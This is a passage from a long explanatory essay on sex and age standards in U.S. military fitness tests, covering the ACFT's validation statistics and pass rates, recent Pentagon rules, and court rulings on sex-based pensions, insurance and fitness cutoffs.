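For about forty years, the Army Physical Fitness Test consisted of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run, with points that depended on age and sex. The Army designed the Army Combat Fitness Test (ACFT) to replace it, with six events: a deadlift, a throw with a heavy ball, push-ups, a shuttle run with a sled and weights (the sprint-drag-carry), a leg tuck while hanging from a bar (later with a plank as an alternative), and a two-mile run. In the version on trial in 2021, everyone needed 60 points on each event, which took the same performance from a 20-year-old man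 and a 50-year-old woman. General Mark Milley had defended the idea when he was the Army's chief of staff, saying that an enemy doesn't ask soldiers their age before shooting them.

### One equation for both sexes

Congress ordered an independent review of the ACFT, which the non-profit research organisation RAND carried out. *Independent Review of the Army Combat Fitness Test* (Hardison, Mayberry and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Army chose the events. Army researchers listed physically demanding tasks that any soldier might face in combat and turned them into a timed course. Soldiers stacked sandbags, got through obstacles, flipped a tyre and threw sandbags over a wall, then hauled an 83 kg dummy off a mock vehicle and dragged it to safety. Testing every soldier on the course would have been impractical, so the researchers looked for simpler events that predicted a soldier's total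 time.

At Fort Riley, 278 men and 46 women did the course and the candidate events. An equation with eight events explained 74% of the variance in course times. At Fort Benning, with 136 men and 16 women, the figure was 84%. The old test's three events explained only 42%. Army leaders began telling the public that the ACFT was about 80% predictive.

*A Critical Review of the Baseline Soldier Physical Readiness Requirements Study* (2021) disputes the 84%. Entering the average event scores into a regression equation should give the average outcome. The average Fort Benning scores give about 268 seconds, but soldiers there took 606 seconds on average to finish the course. They took 262 seconds on the first of its four parts, building a fighting position, so the researchers seem to have fitted the equation to that part alone. They also fitted a new equation at Fort Benning instead of checking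 whether the Fort Riley one worked on new people.

Mixing men and women also raises the share of variance explained, much as pooling raised the lifting test's AUROC. According to the critique, the odds that a random man beat a random woman on the Fort Riley course were 17 to 1. If both sexes' times follow bell curves of equal spread, sex alone would explain about 38% of the variance, nearly as much as the old test's three events.

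RAND's figures for each sex are much lower. The correlation between the ACFT total score and course time was 0.47 among men and 0.37 among women, ignoring the sign. Squaring these gives the share of variance explained, 22% for men and 14% for women. A score that explained a fifth of the variance within each sex, plus the whole gap between the sexes, would still explain about half the variance in the mixed sample. Some of the remaining difference from 74% probably arises because the equation weights the events to fit the course times, whereas the test adds up points.

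### Sit-ups that count against a soldier

The critique also argues that the Army had inadvertently built an equation that detects sex. Its main example is the equation for the old test, which estimates the course time in seconds as

329.6 − 7.19 × push-ups + 3.61 × sit-ups + 0.79 × run time in seconds.

Each extra sit-up adds 3.61 seconds to a soldier's estimated time. A soldier who does 105 sit-ups, the most any woman did at Fort Riley, gets an estimate about two minutes slower than a soldier who does the average of 69 and has the same push-up count and run time.

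Sit-ups are unlikely to make anyone slower at dragging a casualty. The regression more plausibly penalised them because they were a proxy for sex, as height was at the depot. Men did far more push-ups than women and ran faster, but the sexes did about equally well on sit-ups. A woman who can do 60 push-ups is exceptional for her sex and probably does a lot of sit-ups as well, whereas a man who can do 60 may be ordinary. Among soldiers with equal push-ups and run times, a high number of sit-ups therefore suggests that the soldier is a woman. If women took longer over the course than men with the same push-ups and run times, the regression would penalise sit-ups.

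Body size alone could produce the same pattern, because light people tend to be good at push-ups and sit-ups but find an 83 kg dummy harder to move. Fitting the equation to only the 278 men would help separate the explanations. If sit-ups still counted against them, sex could not be the reason.

According to the Army's final report on the study, senior leaders directed the researchers to analyse men and women together because the combat tasks apply equally to both. That is a good reason to time everyone on the same course, but it doesn't show that a given number of push-ups predicts the same time for a man and a woman, which the researchers could have tested.

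The sit-up equation belonged to the old test, so it can't show that the ACFT was unfair. The leg tuck is a more direct problem. The researchers added it because Army leaders wanted an event for core strength, although it didn't improve the predictions. In the eight-event equation, one leg tuck lowered a soldier's predicted course time by about two seconds, as much as running the two miles five seconds faster. An equation lets a soldier make up for a missing leg tuck in other events, but under the ACFT's original rules, a soldier who couldn't do one failed the whole test. Almost half of the women at Fort Riley couldn't do one, compared with about 5% of the men. In mid-2020 the Army let soldiers who couldn't do a leg tuck hold a plank for two minutes instead, and from April 2021 anyone could choose the plank.

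### Correlations from 46 women

At RAND's request, the Army recalculated the Fort Riley results for each sex. The table gives the correlation between each event and the course time, with the signs set so that a positive number means fitter soldiers finished faster. The last column is the p-value for the difference between the sexes, calculated with Fisher's method.

| Event | Men (278) | Women (46) | p |
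|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlift | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Power throw | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Sprint-drag-carry | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Push-ups | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Two-mile run | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Leg tuck | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The two-mile run appears to predict nothing for women. Fisher's method tests this by converting each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n people. The run gives 0.321 for men and 0.010 for women, a difference of 0.311. The standard error of that difference is √(1/275 + 1/43), or 0.164. The difference is 1.9 standard errors, which gives the p-value of 0.06. The 95% interval for the women's correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.30, and the interval for the men's from 0.20 to 0.41, so the run could be nearly as useful for women as for men or slightly misleading.

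The power throw shows a difference in the other direction, with a p-value just under the usual 5% threshold. But with six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about a quarter. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.008, and none of the six comes close. Hardison and colleagues word their findings as if the deadlift also differed significantly between the sexes, but Fisher's method doesn't support that.

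So the data can't show whether any event predicts better for one sex than the other. If the true correlations for the run were 0.31 and 0.01, the Army would have needed about 120 women alongside its 278 men for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 235 women with the correction.

RAND offers two other reasons why the run predicted course times poorly. The women at Fort Riley covered a narrow range of fitness and course times, which weakens correlations. Using a single total time may also hide a link between running and the parts of the course that depend on endurance. Other research has found a fairly strong correlation between aerobic fitness and performance on military tasks, averaging 0.53.

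A correlation measures how tightly people cluster around a line, but Cleary's rule requires the line to be in the right place for each sex. The equation fitted to everyone failed that rule because it predicted that women would finish faster, on average, than they did. It therefore overpredicted their performance, like the depot's shared model in the five-point example.

This complicates the complaint that the ACFT was biased against women. If ACFT points predict performance the way the equation does, a single passing score would pass some women who would do worse on the course than men who narrowly fail. The original leg tuck requirement could still wrongly fail other women, because the ability to do a leg tuck added almost nothing to the prediction.

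The right fix for the overprediction depends on its cause, which may be largely body size. Women in the two studies were on average about 13 cm shorter and 17 kg lighter than the men, but everyone used the same dummy, sandbags and wall. In an earlier phase of the research, taller and heavier women did most of the tasks faster. Adding height and weight to the equation might close much of the gap, but soldiers can't train to be taller, so those measurements would be an odd part of a fitness test.

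The course may also exaggerate the importance of size. Nearly everyone the researchers consulted said that climbing a two-metre wall in full combat load was a job for two soldiers, so the researchers lowered the wall to 1.4 metres and timed soldiers alone. A shorter soldier can be at a disadvantage on the lower wall but still be just as useful in a pair climbing the higher one.

### Who passed the trial version

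The Army ran the ACFT for practice from 2019, without consequences for careers. RAND analysed results up to September 2021, using each soldier's latest test:

| Enlisted soldiers who passed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Army | 92% | 52% |
| Army Reserve | 83% | 41% |
| Army National Guard | 83% | 42% |

These figures are rough. Only about half of the Regular Army's enlisted women had taken the test, compared with 71% of the men, and some soldiers may not have tried hard. RAND also had to leave out everyone with an incomplete test, which raised the pass rates.

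The gap by itself doesn't show that the test is flawed, since the depot's perfectly calibrated test had one nearly as large. RAND questioned whether every job needed the standard. Among the Regular Army's cooks, 85% of the men and 42% of the women passed. The Army says that all soldiers must be ready for combat tasks, but it couldn't give RAND details of any regular programme that trained soldiers in every job for the demanding combat tasks. If failing the test ended careers, the Army could lose many competent cooks and medical staff, and it already struggled to keep the medical staff.

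The ACFT's single standard for both sexes was hard for women and, in several events, very easy for young men. At Fort Sill in 2020, about 60% of new male recruits failed the old test and only 3% failed the ACFT, according to the 2021 critique. Among women, the failure rate fell from 60% to 47%. An 18-year-old man needed 42 push-ups to pass the old test but only ten to pass the ACFT.

### Two standards, divided by job

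The Department of Defense's *DoD Physical Fitness/Body Composition Program* (March 2022) kept a long-standing rule that the services could adjust general fitness standards for age and sex, but standards for the demands of a particular job had to be the same for everyone. That year the Army made the ACFT its official test, with points that depended on sex and age. It also dropped the leg tuck, leaving the plank as the only option. The plank doesn't require the same upper-body strength, and nobody had tested it against the combat course.

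The Army changed the test again in June 2025. The current version, described in the U.S. Army's *Army Fitness Test*, has five events and a maximum of 500 points. Soldiers in 21 combat specialties need 350 points, with at least 60 on each event, on scales that depend on age but not sex. Everyone else needs 300 points on scales that depend on both. The 350-point requirement took effect for active-duty combat soldiers in January 2026.

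The Army dropped the power throw because of its injury risk and its dependence on technique. Among the women at Fort Riley, it had the highest correlation with course time, and RAND's 2022 review listed it among the three events with the most consistent evidence. The Army may have been right about injuries, but the change removed one of its better predictors for women and kept the plank.

Keeping the age adjustment is hard to reconcile with Milley's argument about the enemy. The Army says that age-based scoring accounts for the physical demands of a long career, and that older soldiers often have less demanding roles. But the combat standard applies to everyone who holds a combat specialty, whatever their current assignment. A 45-year-old man can therefore pass with a performance that would fail a 22-year-old woman in the same job. If the passing mark represents what combat requires, it should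 be the same for both. The Army may instead be willing to accept weaker performance in exchange for experience, but then the mark is a staffing policy as well as a measure of ability.

The Pentagon ordered all the services to adopt this arrangement in September 2025 and codified it on 31 August 2026. Air Force Times' *Pentagon codifies fitness standards across branches* (2026) reports that the rules cover more than 80 combat occupations. Troops in those jobs must average 70% on their service's regular fitness test, scored on male standards, and must also take a separate Combat Field Test. Everyone else is scored by sex and age.

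The services interpret the 70% requirement differently, according to Task & Purpose's *Combat troops now need to score at least 70% on fitness tests* (2026). In the Army and the Marine Corps, a strong event can make up for a weak one, as long as every event meets the minimum. The Navy requires 70 points on every event. Someone with scores of 60, 65, 75, 75 and 75 would pass under the Army's rule and fail under the Navy's. Women's pass rates could therefore differ between services even if the women were equally fit.

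### The 400 women Marines

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the single standard by saying that he didn't want his son serving with women who couldn't meet the men's standard. Kehrt (2026), in *Hegseth Made the Fitness Test Harder for Women in Combat Roles*, reports early Marine Corps figures on how many women met it. Of the 422 women in Marine combat jobs, 400 had taken the spring test, and more than 90% reached the new mark of 210 points out of 300.

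Experts told Kehrt that the numbers were too small to predict how women would fare across the military. But the data cover nearly all the women already in Marine combat jobs. Even if all 22 untested women had failed, at least 85% of the whole group would have passed.

The larger difficulty is that those women had chosen combat jobs and had already met job-specific standards that were the same for men and women. Some women who expected to miss the new mark may have moved to other work before it took effect. Suppose the depot manager hires women only if they lift 55 or more, then raises the mark to 56. About 89% of the women already working there would pass, compared with 27% of all the women who apply.

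The Marine result is good evidence that the new rule removes few of the women now serving in these jobs. It doesn't show what share of all women Marines or future recruits would pass, or how many women the higher mark discourages from applying. It also doesn't show that people who score 210 do better in combat than people who score 190, because the figures don't include any measure of combat performance.

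From June 2027 each service must send the Pentagon data that can be analyzed by sex, age and specialty, along with the scientific basis for its standards. These reports will cover more women, but those in combat jobs will still be women who chose them. To learn how a wider group would do, a service would have to test women before they choose a specialty.

A separate Pentagon study of mixed ground combat units may add evidence about performance. Air Force Times reports that critics doubt the study's independence because the Pentagon moved it to another institution and put it under a researcher who had worked on a disputed 2015 study of women in combat roles.

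### Testing for a job and testing for health

The argument for one standard is strongest when the test measures what the job requires. A casualty weighs the same whoever drags them, and suffers if the rescuer isn't strong enough. If the pass mark depended on sex, a commander couldn't tell from a pass whether a soldier could do the task. Women who meet a common standard can also answer anyone who suspects that they got in more easily. The Fort Riley result strengthens this argument. If a shared equation already overpredicts women's performance, a lower pass mark for women would widen the gap in expected performance between men and women who barely pass.

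All of this supports using one standard when a test predicts the job well, but the evidence for the Army's current test is thin. It comes largely from 62 women in two studies, one of which apparently used the wrong outcome. According to the critique, the Army also never set a slowest acceptable time for the combat course. Without that limit, nobody can say how likely a soldier who scores 350 points is to cope, or whether the 350-point standard turns away women who could do the work.

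The regular fitness test is also an indirect measure. RAND notes that the best way to find out whether someone can do a task is to have them do it, and that tasks such as climbing a wall take technique as well as strength. Combat troops now take a field test too, which should be closer to the job. If the field test is good, the single mark on the regular test is justified only if it predicts something about combat performance that the field test misses. An event such as the two-mile run might do that by measuring endurance, but the services would need data from both tests to find out.

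The case for scoring by sex is much stronger for general fitness tests, which are meant to promote health, reduce injuries and encourage regular training. The same run time takes more effort for most women than for most men, because women's peak oxygen uptake is lower on average. A single passing mark would be either too easy to make most young men train or so hard that healthy women failed, as the Fort Sill results illustrate.

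Scoring by sex still has to be tied to health. If injury risk depends on absolute fitness, a woman who does well for her sex could get a good score and still be at high risk. RAND found that slower runners had more injuries among both men and women, and that women soldiers are injured at significantly higher rates. The link between push-ups and injuries was strong in men and limited in women, so the same number of push-ups doesn't indicate the same risk in both. The services could choose the right scale for each event by comparing scores with later injuries in each sex.

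The Pentagon's rules on body composition show that a health standard doesn't always need two scales. The 2022 instruction let the services set maximum body fat at 18 to 26% for men and 26 to 36% for women. The 2026 rules first apply one limit to everybody, a waist less than 0.55 times the person's height, and people who don't meet it get a body-fat assessment. Dividing by height removes some of the difference between the sexes, as it did for grip strength. Using the same limit for both sexes doesn't establish that 0.55 marks the same health risk in men and women, which is again a question of calibration.

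## What courts have counted as equal treatment

Judges have answered the depot's question in disputes over pensions, insurance, firefighting and the FBI. In each of the four cases below, men and women differed on average in a relevant way, and someone challenged how an organisation or a law dealt with the difference. Two courts ruled against charging men and women different prices, even where the cost of covering them differed. A third rejected a single fitness standard that most women failed, and a fourth held that separate standards for men and women could be lawful.

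### Pensions and premiums

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired employees a monthly pension for life. Men and women with the same salary and service got the same monthly amount, but women live longer on average and so collect more in total. The department therefore deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from the pay of comparable men. Justice Stevens, writing for the US Supreme Court in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), accepted the difference in average lifespan but ruled that the higher deductions violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work.

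The Act protects "any individual", and many individual women die younger than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career because of her sex and got nothing in return. The Court asked whether the employer would have treated her differently if she had been a man, and found that it plainly would have.

The department objected that men would subsidise women. Stevens replied that group insurance always involves subsidies, as when healthy workers help pay for the care of sick ones. Life expectancy at birth also differed by race, by 6.3 years in 1973, and nobody thought employers could charge workers different rates by race. The subsidy was fairly small. If all 10,000 men and 2,000 women earned the same, a single rate that raised the same total would cost men about 2.5% more than the old rates and women about 11% less.

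The department's rates were roughly calibrated for each sex, since each paid in proportion to its expected cost. The Court instead required a sex-blind rate, which is too high for one sex and too low for the other. Hedden, by contrast, was inclined to keep calibration in the example of the unlabelled coins.

Chief Justice Burger's dissent makes the best case for that choice. A woman can show that she is strong enough for heavy work by lifting something, but no worker can show in advance how long she will live, so Burger thought a reliable group figure was the most individual treatment available. The dissent also found it odd that the majority would still let an employer give each retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, where insurers were free to offer women less per month.

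A 2004 European directive banned different premiums and benefits for men and women in private insurance, but Article 5(2) let member states exempt insurance for which accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged it. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), with effect from 21 December 2012.

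The judges reasoned that the directive itself treated men and women as comparable for insurance, so an exemption with no end date worked against its purpose. They didn't question the mortality data or decide that sex can never matter. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Advocate General Kokott (2010), the Court's adviser in the case, thought EU lawmakers could in principle have left insurance out of the directive altogether.

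The directive's preamble also states that healthcare differences resulting from physical differences between men and women aren't discrimination. The ruling therefore gives no reason to doubt separate troponin limits.

Insurers may still use sex to estimate total claims and set reserves, as long as it doesn't change what an individual pays or receives, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). They may also use factors correlated with sex if these are true risk factors in their own right. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more of them, but may not set premiums by the driver's size or weight. The depot would have to apply the same distinction to height.

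The Commission also took the view that the ruling did not affect occupational pensions, for which another directive allowed different benefits for men and women on actuarial grounds. So in 2011 Europe banned sex-based pricing in the private market but still allowed it in some employers' schemes. *Manhart* had banned unequal contributions to an employer's fund but did not restrict the private market.

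### A run that most women failed

Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires for the government of British Columbia for three years, and her supervisors found her work satisfactory. In 1994 the government introduced four fitness tests, including a 2.5 km run to be completed in 11 minutes. Meiorin passed the other three, but she exceeded the time limit by 49.4 seconds on her fourth attempt at the run and lost her job. The time limit was a proxy for a peak oxygen uptake of 50 millilitres per kilogram per minute. On their first attempt, 65 to 70% of male applicants passed the tests, compared with 35% of female applicants.

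The province's Court of Appeal saw no discrimination in testing each person against a standard that it took to be necessary. It added that a lower standard for women would discriminate against men who failed their own standard but could have met the women's. The Supreme Court of Canada's *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999) disagreed and restored an arbitrator's order giving Meiorin her job back. Once a standard has been shown to disadvantage women, the Court ruled, the employer must prove that:

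1. it adopted the standard for a purpose rationally connected to the job
2. it honestly believed that the standard was necessary for that purpose
3. the standard is reasonably necessary, meaning that the employer couldn't accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship

The government failed the third step because of how its researchers set the standard. They used the average performance of their test subjects as the minimum, but that average is weak evidence of what the job requires. They also didn't analyse women separately. The main sample had 31 men and 15 women, and a follow-up study had 77 men and 2 women. The Court therefore couldn't tell whether men and women needed the same aerobic capacity to do the work safely, which is the kind of question Cleary's test is used to answer.

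The ruling is closer to equal sensitivity than to the other fairness criteria, because it protects capable women who fail the standard. But the Court required neither equal sensitivity nor equal pass rates. An employer can keep a standard that few women meet if it proves the standard is necessary.

Much therefore depends on who has to prove the point. The Court found only that the government hadn't shown that firefighters need at least 50 millilitres, not that they can manage with less. One firefighter's three good years are weak evidence about rare emergencies, and the tests had followed a coroner's recommendation that only fit people should fight fires on the front line. But the government was better placed than Meiorin to study the question, and its own researchers had recommended studying how the tests affected women.

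### Thirty push-ups or fourteen

Jay Bauer left a university post in 2009 to train as an FBI agent. Trainees had to pass a fitness test with a separate minimum for each sex. On his fifth and last attempt at the FBI Academy, Bauer beat the men's minimum easily in three events:

| Event | Men's minimum | Women's minimum | Bauer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-ups in a minute | 38 | 35 | 49 |
| 300-metre sprint | 52.4 s | 64.9 s | 44.1 s |
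| Push-ups | 30 | 14 | 29 |
| 1.5-mile run | 12:42 | 13:59 | 10:57 |

He lost the job because he was one push-up short, and he sued under Title VII. A trial judge applied the *Manhart* test and ruled for him because a woman with 29 push-ups would have passed.

The appeals court set that ruling aside. Judge King (2016), in *Bauer v. Lynch*, reasoned that equally fit men and women perform differently because their bodies differ. An employer may therefore set different minimums for men and women if they require the same level of fitness, and so impose an equal burden on both sexes. The idea came from a 1982 case about airline weight limits, in which another appeals court said that an airline could let men weigh more than women of the same height. Judge King's court sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the FBI's minimums imposed an equal burden.

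The FBI won the second round of *Bauer v. Sessions* in 2017, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The FBI had set each minimum one standard deviation below the average for that sex among about 320 trainees in 2003, so about 84% of each sex in that group met the push-up minimum. From 2004 to 2012, about 99% of both sexes passed the test. The judge took these matching rates as proof that the test burdened both sexes equally, which comes close to defining equal treatment as equal pass rates.

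The proof is partly circular because the FBI set the minimums from the trainees' own results. Bauer's lawyers argued that the male trainees might have been fitter, compared with other men, than the female trainees were compared with other women. The judge answered that any resulting error would eventually have shown up in the pass rates. But later classes recruited in the same way would pass at equal rates whether or not the burden was equal. Figures from the general public are better evidence. Among people in their thirties, the 60th percentile in a large fitness database was 30 push-ups for men and 15 for women, although that test had a one-minute limit.

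Even if 99% of trainees pass, men and women can still fail at different rates. From 2005 to 2012 the FBI dismissed 33 men and 2 women solely for failing the test. The judge discounted these numbers because Bauer hadn't shown that they were statistically significant, and because they left out 2004, when five women failed the push-ups. If a fifth of the trainees were women, as in the 2003 study, two or fewer of the 35 people dismissed would be women by chance only about 2% of the time. That is a reason to examine the push-up rule more closely, though including 2004 could change the result.

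Under the equal-burden rule, courts also don't ask whether the job requires the minimum, which was the question that decided Meiorin's case. If the depot copied the FBI's method, its pass marks would be 50 for men and 40 for women, and 84% of each sex would pass. The burden would be equal, but the marks would not be based on what handling the crates requires.

### The ban on different cutoffs

Bauer also relied on section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991. It forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting mainly to public employment offices that reported aptitude scores as percentiles within an applicant's own racial group, but it applied the ban to sex as well.

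The FBI's requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women looks like the different cutoff scores that Section 703(l) bans. The appeals court mentioned the ban, then applied its equal-burden rule to both of Bauer's claims without separately explaining how the rule fits the ban's wording. The best defence is that the FBI was testing fitness, and that 30 push-ups for a man and 14 for a woman show the same level of fitness. But employment offices could have said something similar about percentiles within racial groups. The physical explanation is much better founded for push-ups, yet Section 703(l) contains no exception for physical differences.

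*Bauer* was the first appeals court decision to consider sex-normed physical tests directly under Title VII, according to *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII*, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. It binds federal trial courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court relied on *Manhart* and reasoned that an employer who mistreats individual men and individual women because of their sex doesn't escape liability by treating the two groups equally overall, which makes the equal-burden rule harder to defend.

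### Disparate impact since April 2025

An American employer that uses a single standard for both sexes faces a different legal risk, called disparate impact. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1971 and Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, a rule that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it excludes many more women than men. The employer must then show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would exclude fewer women.

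Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a pass rate for one group below four fifths of the other group's as a warning sign. At the depot, the women's rate is 45% of the men's. Section 703(l) would stop the depot from lowering only the women's mark. To reach four fifths with a single mark, the depot would have to lower it from 55 to about 43, and a person who can lift only 43 has an 11% chance of coping with the job. The depot would do better to prove that a mark of 55 is necessary or to change the job, for instance by packing lighter crates.

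Philadelphia's transit authority required police recruits to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that the cutoff had to measure the minimum needed to do the job successfully. The same court upheld the cutoff in 2002, after the authority produced evidence that people who failed the run were much less likely to be able to do the physical parts of the job.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department had already dropped several suits against police and fire departments that February, including some over fitness tests that women failed more often than men. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, told its staff to close the disparate-impact cases it was investigating. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can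 still sue on their own, and some states have similar laws. But few rejected applicants can afford the statistical experts these cases need, so a weakly justified standard is now less likely to face a challenge.

Suits like Bauer's have become somewhat easier to bring. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (June 2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. A year earlier, in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis*, it ruled that a worker who challenges a transfer must show some harm but not a significant one. That fits poorly with the 2017 ruling against Bauer, which required him to show a "significantly greater burden" on men. Neither Supreme Court decision concerned fitness tests or overturned *Bauer*, but together with the change in enforcement, they give employers a reason to prefer a single standard, as the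 Pentagon now does for combat jobs.

### Individuals or groups

Judges who want employers to treat individuals alike can point to the people whom sex-specific standards harm. Bauer did twice as many push-ups as the FBI required of women and still lost the job. Men as a group passed as often as women, but that didn't help him. Comparing groups also requires choosing which groups to compare. The FBI adjusted its minimums for sex but not for age, which also affects push-ups, so a 36-year-old trainee had to meet the same minimum as a 24-year-old of the same sex.

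Courts have reason to compare groups because a rule that is the same for everyone may have been designed around one group. British Columbia tested Meiorin as an individual, and its Court of Appeal thought that was enough to treat her equally. The pass rates for men and women were the first sign that the standard itself might be flawed. The Supreme Court of Canada argued that if judges ask only whether an employer can accommodate one unusual person, they never examine the rule by which that person counts as unusual.

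The two positions are compatible when an employer can find out what the job requires. A gap in pass rates is then a reason to check the standard, and if the standard is necessary, the employer can apply it to everyone. Neither British Columbia nor the FBI had found out what the job required. Both carefully listed the job's tasks but then based their minimums on how the people they tested had performed.

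Pensions are harder, because no test can show how long someone will live. A single rate makes men pay more than their expected cost, and separate rates make women who die young pay extra for years of benefits they never receive. Better mortality data would make the rates for each sex more accurate, but wouldn't settle which of these groups should bear the cost.
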